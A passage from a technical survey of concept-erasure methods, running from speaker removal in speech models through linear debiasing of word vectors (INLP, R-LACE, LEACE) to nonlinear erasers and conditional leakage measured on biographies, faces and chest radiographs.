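Other researchers remove the speaker from the internal vectors of large speech models, usually to make the words easier to recognise or to give a recording a new voice. Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023) studied two models that had learned from unlabelled speech by predicting what comes next. They averaged the vectors for each speaker and for each speech sound, then used principal component analysis to find the main directions in each set. The speaker directions were nearly at right angles to the sound directions, so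 projecting out the speaker directions removed little information about the sounds, and it also made the sounds easier to tell apart.

This method is the same as inter-dataset variability compensation, with speakers in place of datasets. The number of speakers again limits how many directions it can find. Liu, Tang and Goldwater still found that the projection also removed information about speakers who had not been used to compute it. But *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* found leakage after LEACE, so success with new speakers can't be assumed, even when the method is nearly the same.

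*Eta-WavLM* (2025) starts from speaker vectors instead of speaker labels. It fits a linear equation that predicts each WavLM vector *s* from the speaker vector *d* of the same recording,

*s* = *Ad* + *b* + η,

and keeps the remainder η, the part that the equation can't predict. In the data used for the fit, η is uncorrelated with *d*, so no linear formula can predict *d* from η better than a constant would.

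A linear probe may still be able to identify the speaker. Suppose three speakers have *d* = −1, 0 and 1, and one coordinate of their WavLM vectors averages 1, 0 and 1. The best straight line through these points is flat, at 2/3, so the remainders average 1/3, −2/3 and 1/3. They are uncorrelated with *d*, but a linear probe trained on the speakers' names can still pick out the second speaker.

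## Linear concept erasure in text models, 2016 to 2023

Text researchers began using projections because of stereotypes in word vectors. A word vector is a list of a few hundred numbers that an algorithm computes from the words that usually appear near a given word, so words with related meanings get similar vectors. The difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" is close to the difference between those for "king" and "queen", so a program can complete the analogy "man is to king as woman is to ..." by arithmetic. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) showed that with vectors trained on Google News articles, the same arithmetic completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to ..." with "homemaker".

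### Deleting a gender direction

Their main remedy, called hard debiasing, has three steps:

1. Find the gender direction. Take ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father". Subtract each pair's average from both of its words, compute the covariance of what is left, and keep the leading eigenvector. (The method also allows larger sets of words and more than one direction.)
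2. Neutralize. For every word that should not depend on gender, such as "nurse", subtract the component along this direction and rescale the vector to length 1.
3. Equalize. For pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", replace the parts outside the gender direction with their average, and place the two words symmetrically along the direction. Every neutralized word is then equally similar to both.

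The first step of hard debiasing works like nuisance attribute projection (NAP), with a pair of words in place of a speaker. "Mother" and "father" are like one person's calls from two phones. Subtracting the pair's average from each vector removes what they share and leaves the effect of gender. But NAP projects every vector, while hard debiasing keeps the gender component of words that are gendered by definition.

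To test the result, Bolukbasi and colleagues generated 150 analogies to "she" and "he" and asked ten people to judge each one. At least half of the judges saw a gender stereotype in 19% of the analogies before debiasing and in 6% afterwards. The embedding now completed "he is to doctor as she is to ..." with "physician" instead of "nurse". Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy hardly changed.

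The analogy test depends on the difference between "she" and "he", which is close to the direction that the method deletes. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested how much gender information remained in the other directions. They labelled words as male or female by their original position between "he" and "she", leaving out words that are gendered by definition. They used the debiased vectors to group the 1,000 most strongly gendered words into two clusters. The clusters matched the labels for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. A classifier with a Gaussian kernel, trained on 1,000 words and tested on 4,000 others, labelled 88.9% correctly, compared with 98.3% on the original vectors.

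A second method did no better. It trained new word vectors to concentrate gender in the last coordinate, which users could then drop. The new classifier was still right 96.5% of the time.

Since the labels came from the "he" and "she" direction, these results show that the remaining directions largely duplicate it. Dehak found something similar in joint factor analysis, where both the speaker factors and the channel factors could be used to identify the speaker. Gonen and Goldberg explain that removing one direction leaves most distances between words almost unchanged. "Nurse" moves away from explicitly female words but stays close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

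Not all of this remaining information is bias. The most female words in the test included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male ones included "rookie" and "training camp". A classifier can separate many such words by topic, and useful word vectors have to distinguish topics. But Gonen and Goldberg worried that a program sorting job applications, for example, could learn to favour men from these cues.

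### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, replaced the hand-picked word pairs with trained probes. Their method, iterative nullspace projection or INLP, works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the vectors.
2. Project all the vectors onto the classifier's nullspace, which consists of the directions at right angles to its weights. The classifier now gives every vector the same score.
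3. Train a new linear classifier on the projected vectors and project again.
4. Stop when no new linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common value, and combine all the projections into one matrix.

INLP therefore tests each removal with a retrained probe, though only a linear one. On word vectors, 35 rounds lowered the accuracy of a linear gender classifier from 100% to 49.3%. Ten rounds of INLP, which learns the directions it removes, lowered accuracy to 54.4%, while deleting ten directions chosen from word pairs lowered it only to 80.7%.

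The nonlinear tests gave conflicting results. The words no longer formed male and female clusters, and a classifier with a Gaussian kernel did no better than chance. But a small neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender 85.0% of the time. If Ravfogel and colleagues had run only the first two tests, the gender information would have seemed to be gone.

They also tested INLP on biographies, where a classifier had to predict each person's profession. They measured bias as the gap between women and men in how often the classifier identified their profession correctly. With vectors from the language model BERT, INLP lowered this gap, averaged over professions, from 0.184 to 0.095. It deleted up to 300 directions, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

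Removing an attribute reduced accuracy more when the attribute was strongly correlated with the task. In one experiment, a classifier predicted whether Twitter messages were happy or sad, and INLP removed information about the writer's dialect group. When the two groups were equally common among happy messages, accuracy fell from 76% to 75%. When one group wrote 80% of the happy messages and 20% of the sad ones, it fell from 84% to 67%.

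### A game between a projection and a probe

INLP always deletes the direction that the current probe uses, which need not be the best one to delete. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, therefore choose the projection and the probe together. For vectors *x* with labels *z*, a loss ℓ, probe weights θ and a projection *P* that deletes *k* directions, they solve

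min over θ, max over *P*, of Σ ℓ(*z*, θ′*Px*).

The probe is trained to minimize the loss, and the projection is chosen to maximize it. Adversarial training of an encoder has the same structure, but here the encoder is fixed and only a projection can change its output.

If the probe is a linear regression and *z* is a single number, the solution is to delete one direction, the covariance between *x* and *z*. For classification they found no such formula, partly because the average of two projections is usually not a projection, which makes the search difficult. Their algorithm, R-LACE, searches a larger set that includes these averages. It repeats three steps:

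1. Adjust the probe slightly to lower the loss.
2. Adjust the matrix *P* slightly to raise the loss.
3. Move *P* to the nearest matrix in the permitted set.

A small example shows why INLP can delete too much. Suppose half of all calls come from a desk phone (*z* = 1) and half from a mobile (*z* = −1). Each vector has two numbers, with overall mean zero. The first has an average of 1 on the desk phone and −1 on the mobile, and the second has an average of 0 on both. The covariance matrix of *x* is

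Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]],

and the covariance between *x* and *z* is *c* = (1, 0). The first number contains a phone effect and also something about the voice, which is why it is correlated with the second.

The best linear regression has weights Σ⁻¹*c* = (2/3, −1/3). The second number has no covariance with the phone, but subtracting part of it cancels some of the voice in the first. This regression explains 67% of the variance of *z*. If INLP uses it as its probe, it deletes the direction (2, −1) and keeps the direction (1, 2). A new regression can still explain about 7% of the variance of *z*, so INLP needs a second round, which deletes the only direction left. The game's solution deletes the direction (1, 0) and keeps all of the second number.

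*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) also treats INLP and R-LACE as versions of one game between a predictor and an eraser, played with different rules and constraints.

### Equal averages and linear guardedness

*LEACE* settled when a linear removal is complete. It proves that three statements are equivalent for a vector *x* and a categorical attribute *z*:

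- No linear probe has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss. This is linear guardedness.
- The average of *x* is the same for every value of *z*.
- Cov(*x*, *z*) = 0, which means that no coordinate of *x* is correlated with *z*.

The proof has three short parts. A linear probe computes a score *b* + *a*′*x*.

*Equal averages imply guardedness.* Suppose every category has the same average vector μ. A linear probe's average score in each category is then *b* + *a*′μ. For a convex loss, the average loss over a set of scores is at least the loss at their average (Jensen's inequality), so replacing every score with *b* + *a*′μ cannot raise the expected loss. This replacement is a constant guess, so for every linear probe, some constant guess does at least as well.

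*Guardedness implies zero covariance.* Let *z* be 0 or 1, with a share *p* of ones. Under the logistic loss, the best constant guess gives every vector the probability *p*. At this guess, where *a* = 0, the slope of the expected loss with respect to *a* is the average of (*p* − *z*)*x*, which equals −Cov(*x*, *z*). If the covariance is not zero, moving *a* slightly in its direction lowers the loss, so a linear probe does better than the constant guess. With more than two categories, the same argument applies to the score of each category.

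*Zero covariance is the same as equal averages.* For *z* equal to 0 or 1, Cov(*x*, *z*) = *p*(1 − *p*)(μ₁ − μ₀), where *p* is the share of examples with *z* = 1, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the averages of *x* for *z* = 1 and *z* = 0. This is zero exactly when the averages are equal. With more categories, the covariance of *x* with each category's indicator is that category's share times the difference between its average and the overall average.

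An eraser of the form *r*(*x*) = *Px* + *b* changes Cov(*x*, *z*) to *P* Cov(*x*, *z*), so it guarantees linear guardedness exactly when *P* sends every column of Cov(*x*, *z*) to zero. Deleting one direction is therefore always enough for an attribute with two values, and an attribute with *K* values needs at most *K* − 1 deletions. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues had concluded from INLP that dozens to hundreds of directions span the gender information in word vectors. The theorem suggests that, at least for linear probes, this number is due more to how INLP searches than to how the vectors represent gender.

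*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had already shown this in experiments. Its method, mean projection, deletes only the direction between the two class averages. It protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the neighbours of random words less.

The theorem also affects how to test an eraser. He and colleagues point out that a linear probe trained on the same data as LEACE must perform at chance, so its failure is no evidence that the erasure works on new data.

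### The smallest change

Many projections satisfy the condition, and *LEACE* finds the one that changes the vectors least on average. Let μ be the mean of *x*, let *A* be the inverse square root of its covariance Σ, and let *Q* be the orthogonal projection onto the columns of *A* Cov(*x*, *z*). The eraser is

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *A*⁻¹*QA*(*x* − μ).

It works in four steps:

1. Subtract the mean.
2. Multiply by *A*, which "whitens" the data so that every direction has variance 1 and no two directions are correlated.
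3. Pick out the part that is correlated with *z*.
4. Convert that part back to the original scale and subtract it from *x*.

(If Σ has no inverse, pseudoinverses take the place of the inverses.)

The proof that this is the smallest change treats each output coordinate separately. Apart from a constant, each is a weighted sum of the original coordinates that must be uncorrelated with *z*. Finding the permitted sum closest to the original coordinate in mean square is an ordinary least-squares regression. Whitening makes this easy to solve, because two weighted sums of whitened coordinates are uncorrelated exactly when their weights are at right angles. The permitted sums are therefore those whose weights are at right angles to the columns of *A* Cov(*x*, *z*), and orthogonal projection gives the nearest one. Because this minimises the error in every coordinate separately, the same eraser is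 also the best one if some coordinates or directions matter more than others.

When *z* has two values, the formula simplifies to

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *c* · [*c*′Σ⁻¹(*x* − μ)] / [*c*′Σ⁻¹*c*].

The first bracket is the output of the best linear regression, apart from a constant factor. So LEACE measures the attribute along the direction that INLP would delete first, but subtracts along *c*, the direction that mean projection deletes.

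In the example with two phones, *c*′Σ⁻¹*x* = (2*x*₁ − *x*₂)/3 and *c*′Σ⁻¹*c* = 2/3, so LEACE subtracts *x*₁ − *x*₂/2 from the first number. That leaves (*x*₂/2, *x*₂), where *x*₂/2 is the best linear estimate of *x*₁ from *x*₂. The mean squared change is the variance of *x*₁ − *x*₂/2, which is 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The table compares the methods.

| Method | Result | Mean squared change | Linearly guarded |
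|---|---|---|---|
| INLP with regression, one round | Only the component along (1, 2) | 1.2 | No |
| INLP with regression, two rounds | (0, 0) | 4 | Yes |
| Mean projection, or the regression game | (0, *x*₂) | 2 | Yes |
| LEACE | (*x*₂/2, *x*₂) | 1.5 | Yes |
| Subtracting each phone's average | (*x*₁ − *z*, *x*₂) | 1 | Yes |

LEACE changes the vectors less than mean projection does, but it doesn't keep more information. Both results depend only on *x*₂, and each can be computed from the other. The same is true in general if both methods remove only the directions spanned by the columns of Cov(*x*, *z*), since two vectors that become identical under one method also become identical under the other. A sufficiently flexible probe, retrained from scratch, should therefore recover as much after LEACE as after mean projection. The smaller change matters when the next part of the system is already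 trained and stays fixed, as in a language model with LEACE applied between its layers.

On BERT vectors of biographies, LEACE reduced a logistic gender classifier to chance accuracy while changing the vectors only slightly. R-LACE came close but took about a hundred times as long, and INLP did not reach chance with a small change. Later methods that also target nonlinear probes can still use LEACE as a first stage. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) does so because its technique for matching whole distributions does not explicitly make the averages equal.

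### The same algebra in speech

Using the theorem, we can check from the formulas alone which of the older speech methods achieve linear guardedness.

NAP does not guarantee linear guardedness, because it ranks directions by variance, while guardedness depends on the difference between the averages, however small. In the earlier example with two networks, NAP kept the small coordinate that identified the network. An eraser fitted to the network label would delete that coordinate but leave the much larger phone effect unless it was also given phone labels. NAP needs only speaker labels, so it can reduce effects that nobody has identified.

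Inter-dataset variability compensation can give linear guardedness for the dataset label. If *P* deletes every direction in which the dataset averages *m*ᵢ differ, then *Pm*ᵢ − *Pm*ⱼ = *P*(*m*ᵢ − *m*ⱼ) = 0 for every pair. With two datasets, this is the same calculation as mean projection, which appeared eight years later.

Aronowitz's version with six subsets deleted all five possible directions, so it met the condition. The version with 12 subsets deleted ten of a possible eleven and may have narrowly missed it. Using LEACE would probably have changed little, because the back end was trained on the projected vectors, and LDA and PLDA can adapt to any reversible linear change. The choice of method would have mattered only because of length normalization, which is nonlinear.

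The speech results also suggest how much of a concept can remain in vectors that are linearly guarded against it. With six subsets, the removal already met the linear standard at an equal error rate of 4.22%, but deleting directions in which the datasets differed in spread lowered the rate to 3.05%. The comparison is imperfect because the test calls came from another collection, and deleting some of the extra directions may have helped by reducing a difference in averages between the two collections.

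*LEACE* shows that if the label of every vector is known when the eraser is applied, the smallest change that gives zero covariance is to subtract the average of the vector's category and add back the overall average (last row of the table). This method is even older. Apart from the constant, BN and K did the same when they subtracted each recorder's average vector. Cepstral mean subtraction also does this with frames, treating each recording as its own category, so no linear probe on single frames can then identify which recording a frame came from.

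### Information that returns through a later classifier

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) showed in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* that a linear classifier trained on erased vectors for another task can reveal the erased attribute even when no linear probe can find it. This can happen when the classifier has more than two possible answers. Many researchers had assumed that such a classifier could not reveal the attribute.

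Suppose desk-phone calls lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and mobile calls lie at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with all four points equally common. Calls from both types of phone average (0, 0), so the phone type is linearly guarded. A classifier with one answer for each point scores each answer by the dot product of the vector with that point, then chooses the answer with the highest score. It identifies all four points correctly, and a second linear classifier that receives only this answer can identify the phone type every time. This is possible because choosing the highest score is a nonlinear step, even though the scores are linear.

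Such leakage is limited when a linear classifier has only two possible answers. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women, and no linear probe predicts gender with more than 52% accuracy. Then the share of men who get a given answer can differ from the share of women who get it by at most 4 percentage points. If the shares differed by more, the classifier's answers would predict gender with more than 52% accuracy.

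Ravfogel and colleagues applied R-LACE to BERT vectors of biographies, then tested whether a second classifier could recover gender from the first classifier's answers. When the first classifier was trained specifically to reveal gender, four to eight possible answers were enough for the second to recover it almost perfectly. For 15 random pairs of professions, classifiers trained only to predict the profession revealed much less about gender than classifiers trained to reveal it.

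*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) found that a nonlinear probe with a kernel could still identify gender more than 99% of the time after linear erasure.

### Damage to the task

Erasers can also remove too much. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) found that a probe trained to predict a concept also gives weight to other features, even under the most favourable conditions. Deleting whatever the probe uses therefore damages those features. The example with two phones shows one way this can happen, since the first regression gave the second number a weight of −1/3 even though that number's average did not depend on the phone.

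The damage from INLP grows with the number of rounds. *LEACE* reports an experiment on BERT with 18 parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, while LEACE removed 17. After the INLP rounds, a classifier could still identify the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one.

LEACE avoids the unnecessary deletions, but it still removes information useful for the task when the attribute and the task are correlated. If most nurses in the data are women, the average vectors of women and men differ partly because of nursing, so making the averages equal removes some of the information about profession. On the biographies, LEACE lowered the accuracy of an existing profession classifier from 79.3% to 77.3% and the gap between women and men from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the erased vectors raised accuracy to 78.1%,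 but it also raised the gap to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the improvement.

The retrained classifier could do this without violating the theorem, because women and men can have the same average overall and still have different averages among nurses. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues had anticipated this problem in 2020. In their fair classification experiments, they trained each INLP probe on people from a single, randomly chosen profession, so that the projections would also remove differences between women and men in the same job.

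## Nonlinear erasure and conditional leakage, 2022 to 2026

Probes can still recover an attribute in two ways after a linear eraser such as LEACE is applied. A nonlinear probe can use any difference between two groups other than their averages, and a linear probe can sometimes find the attribute among people who share a task label. Most erasers built since 2022 address the first kind of leakage, but the second can remain even when they succeed.

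### Protection against one kernel

R-LACE, the game between a projection and a linear probe, uses its vectors only through dot products. In 2022 Ravfogel and colleagues replaced each dot product with a kernel, as kernel NAP had done in speech, so that the projection deletes a direction in a much larger space. Their method has three steps:

1. Give each vector a list of 1,024 features whose dot products approximate the kernel. (Without the approximation, the computing time grows with the fourth power of the number of examples.)
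2. Play the linear game on these features and delete one direction.
3. Train a small network to turn each original vector into a new one of the same length whose features match the erased features.

One experiment removed gender from word vectors, where probes with every kernel had been more than 99% accurate. After erasure, new probes with the same kernel and settings as the eraser were 59% accurate on average for polynomial kernels and 69% for Gaussian ones. But when the eraser used a polynomial kernel, a polynomial probe with different settings was still 98% accurate, and a network with one hidden layer was 97% accurate whichever kernel the eraser used. In a separate test, the association of men's and women's names with science and art fell from 1.56 to about 0.74 with every kernel, including the linear one, so this test would not have revealed the difference between the erasers.

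A small example shows why the protection doesn't carry over. Suppose a coordinate *x* is +1 or −1 on a desk phone, equally often. On a mobile it is 0 in three calls out of four, and otherwise +2 or −2, again equally often. On both phones, *x* averages 0 and *x*² averages 1, so a probe that combines *x* and *x*² can't beat a constant guess. But *x*⁴ averages 1 on the desk phone and 4 on the mobile. A probe that also uses *x*⁴ can identify the phone every time, since *x*⁴ − 4*x*² + 2 is negative for desk phones and positive for mobiles. Akbari and colleagues say that the kernel methods protect only against linear adversaries within one feature space.

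### Scattered groups and matched distributions

Later methods aim to make the vectors fully independent of the attribute. KRaM, from 2023, draws on rate-distortion theory, which measures how many bits a set of vectors takes up at a given precision. It trains a network to scatter the vectors of people with the same attribute value, which takes more bits, until they no longer form a recognisable group. In the usual formula, though, the number of bits depends only on the covariance, and two groups with the same covariance can still differ in shape, like the two phones above. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* raises another objection, that the network is an invertible function and training only brings it close to losing information. When Akbari and colleagues trained new probes after applying KRaM and several other methods, even the best method left accuracy 8 to 14 points above the majority rate.

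LEOPARD, which *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* introduced in 2025, goes back to a projection, *P* = *UU*′, where *U* has *r* columns. Training minimises

γ‖*U*′*U* − *I*‖² + MMD².

The first term keeps *P* close to a true projection. The second is the squared maximum mean discrepancy between the projected vectors of the two groups. For vectors *a* from one group and *b* from the other, and a Gaussian kernel *k*, it is

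MMD² = mean *k*(*a*, *a*′) + mean *k*(*b*, *b*′) − 2 mean *k*(*a*, *b*),

which is zero only if the two distributions are identical. For the two phones above and *k*(*a*, *b*) = exp(−(*a* − *b*)²/2), the value is 0.57 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.53 = 0.15, so the measure detects a difference that the averages and variances miss. Aronowitz had deleted directions in which speech datasets differed in average or in spread. LEOPARD extends this to differences of any kind.

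However, a projection can only keep or delete a direction. In the earlier example with standard deviations of 1 and 3, LEOPARD would have to delete the whole coordinate, although its sign is independent of the phone. If every direction contains a trace of the attribute, independence requires deleting all of them. The user therefore chooses *r*, and a smaller *r* removes more of the attribute and more of everything else. The trained matrix is only approximately a projection, so the last step replaces it with the nearest true projection, which may erase slightly less well.

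### Obliviator and the cost of each step

Akbari and colleagues replaced the projection with a network in Obliviator. It relies on the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, which takes nonlinear features of two variables, computes the covariance of every pair of features, and adds up the squares. With a Gaussian kernel, HSIC is zero only if the variables are independent. The network turns a vector into *z* and minimises

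HSIC(*z*, *s*) − τ₁ HSIC(*z*, *x*) − τ₂ HSIC(*z*, *x*ᵢ) − τ₃ HSIC(*z*, *y*),

where *s* is the attribute to remove, *x* the original vector, *x*ᵢ the vector at the start of the current round, and *y* the task label. Without task labels, the last term drops out.

Obliviator works in rounds because the terms compete, and a single optimisation would probably reach a poor compromise between them. In each round, it trains the network and then searches for functions of *z* that correlate strongly with the information to keep and not at all with *s*. The values of these functions become the input to the next round.

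After each round of erasure, Akbari and colleagues trained new probes for the attribute and the task. Plotting one accuracy against the other gives a utility-erasure curve, which shows how much task accuracy is lost as leakage falls. They measured leakage as the highest accuracy that any of several nonlinear probes reached on the attribute, and continued erasing until it was close to the majority rate. On biographies, the curve depended on the language model that had produced the vectors. With DeepSeek vectors and profession labels, Obliviator removed gender with only a mild loss of profession accuracy. With BERT vectors, the loss was much larger. They infer that the loss reflects how a particular model has arranged its information, and not necessarily a real link between gender and profession.

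The guarantee applies to the true value of HSIC. The network minimises an estimate from a sample, balanced against three competing terms, so training can stop while some dependence remains.

Akbari and colleagues found that erasure reduced accuracy more on Twitter messages in which dialect and mood were correlated than on a balanced sample, as it had with INLP. They attribute this to a biased estimate of the dependence. But the association in such a sample is real, and even a perfect estimate would not have eliminated the loss.

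### An eraser with a decoder

Simai and colleagues object to using HSIC to measure how much of *x* survives. Multiplying *z* by a tiny number loses no information, yet it pushes HSIC(*z*, *x*) towards zero. Their method, from October 2026, replaces the preservation terms with a decoder. An encoder computes *z* = *e*(*x*), and a decoder *d* receives *z* together with the true concept *c* and tries to rebuild *x*. The loss is

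‖*x* − *d*(*z*, *c*)‖² + λ HSIC(*z*, *c*).

The decoder already has *c*, so there is no benefit to encoding it in *z* as well. In the Anna and Ben example, *z* needs to contain only the number that depends on the speaker.

If *z* is independent of *c*, the information it keeps about *x* is

*I*(*x*; *z*) = *H*(*x*|*c*) − *H*(*x*|*z*, *c*).

The data fix the first term on the right. The second is the uncertainty about *x* that remains given *z* and *c*, and a perfect decoder makes it zero. An encoder that achieves independence and perfect reconstruction therefore keeps as much information about *x* as any independent vector can.

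The theorem assumes that *x* combines the concept with other, independent content, and that both can be worked out exactly from *x*. Gender in biographies comes close to meeting the second requirement, because a probe on the original vectors predicts it with more than 99% accuracy. The coordinate with standard deviations of 1 and 3 doesn't meet it, because a value of 0.5 can come from either phone. In that case, the decoder can rebuild *x* only if *z* distinguishes every value of *x*, and such a *z* also contains the evidence about the phone. Simai and colleagues add that training may not satisfy the two conditions even when they can be satisfied.

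They tested the erased vectors with several kinds of new probe. The table shows how accurately the probes predicted gender in biographies and the dialect-based race label in two collections of Twitter messages. The task for one collection was detecting mentions of other users, and for the other it was detecting mood.

| Probe | Gender, biographies | Race, mention task | Race, mood task |
|---|---|---|---|
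| Always the most common value | 53.7% | 50.1% | 63.1% |
| Four-layer network | 55.6% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
| SVM with a Gaussian kernel | 54.3% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 57.3% | 62.4% |

After erasure, probes for profession scored between 73% and 75% on the same biography vectors, down from 80.5%. Profession accuracy was about 74% when the main gender probe was right about 56% of the time. At the same level of leakage, profession accuracy for Obliviator was about 61% with profession labels and 56% without. These comparisons use the best of five training runs for each method, so they somewhat overstate how well all the methods perform.

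The nearest-neighbour probe, the simplest of the three, found the most leakage in two of the three columns, which is a good reason to try several kinds of probe. The last column is weak evidence because accuracy changes only when a vector changes the best guess. Suppose the vectors show that half of the messages have a 55% chance of coming from the larger group and the other half have a 71% chance. The vectors then contain information about the group, but the best guess is still the larger group for every message, so accuracy stays at 63%.

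A direct test of independence is more informative. Simai and colleagues computed HSIC on new messages and compared it with its values after shuffling the race labels. At their threshold, about one sample in 20 should fail by chance. With 1,000 messages per sample, none of the 20 samples failed for either task. With 5,000, 13 failed for the mention task and 10 for the mood task. The remaining dependence is small but detectable with enough labelled messages.

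In another experiment, the researchers changed a language model's internal vectors with an existing steering method that matches the averages and covariances of toxic and non-toxic text. New probes identified toxicity correctly 71.3% of the time from the changed vectors, and 84.9% of the time when the researchers first reversed the change with its exact inverse. A reversible change loses no information, so the first set of probes missed information worth at least 13.6 percentage points of accuracy.

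### Leakage within a task label

He and colleagues illustrate how a fully independent vector can still leak conditionally. Their example uses two fair coin tosses, *w* and *z*, and a vector that is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ (the exclusive-or). The vector alone does not help predict *z*, but together with *w* it determines *z* exactly.

In that example *w* and *z* are unrelated, and a different vector could have avoided the problem. When they are associated, any useful vector that protects *z* overall has some conditional leakage. Let *w* and *z* be 0 or 1, and let *q* be the share of examples with *w* = 1. For each task label *w*, let μ be the average vector, ρ the share of examples with *z* = 1, and *c* the covariance between the vector and *z*. Then

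Cov(*x*, *z*) = (1 − *q*)*c*₀ + *qc*₁ + *q*(1 − *q*)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀).

Linear guardedness makes the left side zero. If *w* and *z* are associated, ρ₁ and ρ₀ differ, and if the vector keeps a linear signal for the task, μ₁ and μ₀ differ. If both differ, the last term is not zero, so *c*₀ and *c*₁ can't both be zero. For at least one task label, a linear probe can therefore find *z* among the examples with that label.

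Suppose that a dataset has equal numbers of nurses and surgeons, and that women make up 80% of the nurses and 20% of the surgeons. One coordinate is 1 for every nurse and −1 for every surgeon. Women average 0.6 and men −0.6, and an eraser that subtracts these averages gives the following values:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Surgeons | −1.6 | −0.4 |

After the erasure, women and men both average 0 on the coordinate. But anyone who knows a person's profession can now determine their gender from the coordinate every time, whereas before the erasure it added no information about gender once the profession was known. The erasure also reduced the distance between female nurses and male surgeons, the two largest groups, from 2 units to 0.8.

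He and colleagues prove the corresponding result for full independence. If *w* and *z* are associated, a vector independent of *z* but informative about *w* must reveal something about *z* among examples with the same task label. Better training can't prevent this, either for Obliviator or for the encoder with a decoder.

Full independence also limits accuracy. He and colleagues cite earlier work by Han Zhao and Geoffrey Gordon, which found that errors are unavoidable when the groups have different base rates. If a vector is independent of gender, any classifier that uses it labels the same share *t* of women and of men as nurses. In the example, 80% of women and 20% of men are nurses, so the classifier is wrong about at least |0.8 − *t*| of the women and |0.2 − *t*| of the men. The two error rates add up to at least 0.6, so they average at least 30%.

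Simai and colleagues ran a simulation with three hidden numbers, making one increasingly dependent on the concept being erased. New probes for the concept stayed at chance throughout. The dependent number became gradually harder to recover after erasure as its dependence grew, while the two unrelated numbers remained almost perfectly recoverable.

### Faces and chest radiographs

He and colleagues measured leakage with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen example with the attribute scores higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The conditional version compares only examples with the same task label.

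The first test used celebrity photographs from the CelebA collection, with 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, and four vision models. After LEACE, a linear probe scored 0.54 to 0.55 on new people, and a network probe scored 0.86 to 0.90. The conditional scores were also 0.86 to 0.90, so most of this leakage is the ordinary kind that nonlinear probes can still detect after linear erasure. The linear attackers' scores are better evidence for the covariance identity. With vectors from the model CLIP, a linear attacker who knew the task label scored 0.579 on average and 0.619 on the most strongly associated third of the pairs.

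The chest radiographs are a harder case. The task was to detect a collapsed lung without revealing whether there was a chest tube, but among the 19,237 images, 88% of those with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. TC-LEACE is He and colleagues' own eraser.

| AUROC | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
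| Collapsed lung, network probe | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, combined attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

The diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886. After LEACE, an attacker with the vectors but not the diagnosis reached 0.804. Within a diagnosis, the attacker still scored 0.771, so the vectors reveal information about the tube beyond the diagnosis, which a comparison of the first two numbers would miss.

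LEACE also made linear classifiers perform worse. Almost three quarters of the loss came from comparisons between images that differed in both tube and diagnosis. A collapsed lung with a tube became harder to detect than one without, in the same way that the female nurses moved towards the male surgeons.

### Erasing within each task label

TC-LEACE (task-conditional LEACE) removes *c*₀ and *c*₁ instead of Cov(*x*, *z*). On the data used to fit it, patients with and without a tube then have the same average vector within each diagnosis. It removes at most two directions and, once fitted, needs no labels for new images. The remaining covariance with the tube is (ρ₁ − ρ₀) Cov(*x*, *w*), which is what the diagnosis alone would produce. In the example with nurses, TC-LEACE would leave the coordinate unchanged.

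TC-LEACE recovered about three quarters of the performance that the linear probe had lost after LEACE, with almost the same conditional leakage. The linear attacker did slightly better after TC-LEACE than after LEACE, probably because only 170 images showed a tube without a collapsed lung, too few to estimate one of the directions well. When He and colleagues fitted and tested the erasers on the same images, linear attackers scored 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnoses after LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. On the photographs, TC-LEACE helped only when the association was strong, and the planned test over all 85 pairs was not significant after correction for multiple testing.

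A method proposed for medical vectors did worse than no erasure. It subtracts the average difference between patients with and without the sensitive attribute, as in the example with nurses, and this raised the network attacker's conditional AUROC by 0.066 to 0.142 above its value on the original vectors.

SPLINCE, by Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, makes Cov(*x*, *z*) zero while leaving Cov(*x*, *w*) unchanged, which is possible unless the two covariances point in the same direction. This can help a task classifier that is already in use and won't be retrained. But SPLINCE deletes the same information as LEACE, so linear classifiers retrained without regularisation make identical predictions after either method. On the radiographs, retrained linear probes differed by at most 0.009. SPLINCE also can't avoid conditional leakage, because it is designed to preserve the difference between μ₁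 and μ₀ that makes the last term of the identity nonzero.

*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* changes the vectors before erasure so that the task and the unwanted concept share less information. When existing erasers were then applied, worst-group accuracy rose by 21.9 points on average, with similar leakage. The covariance identity still applies, since it holds for any vector.

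### Speakers who use only one channel

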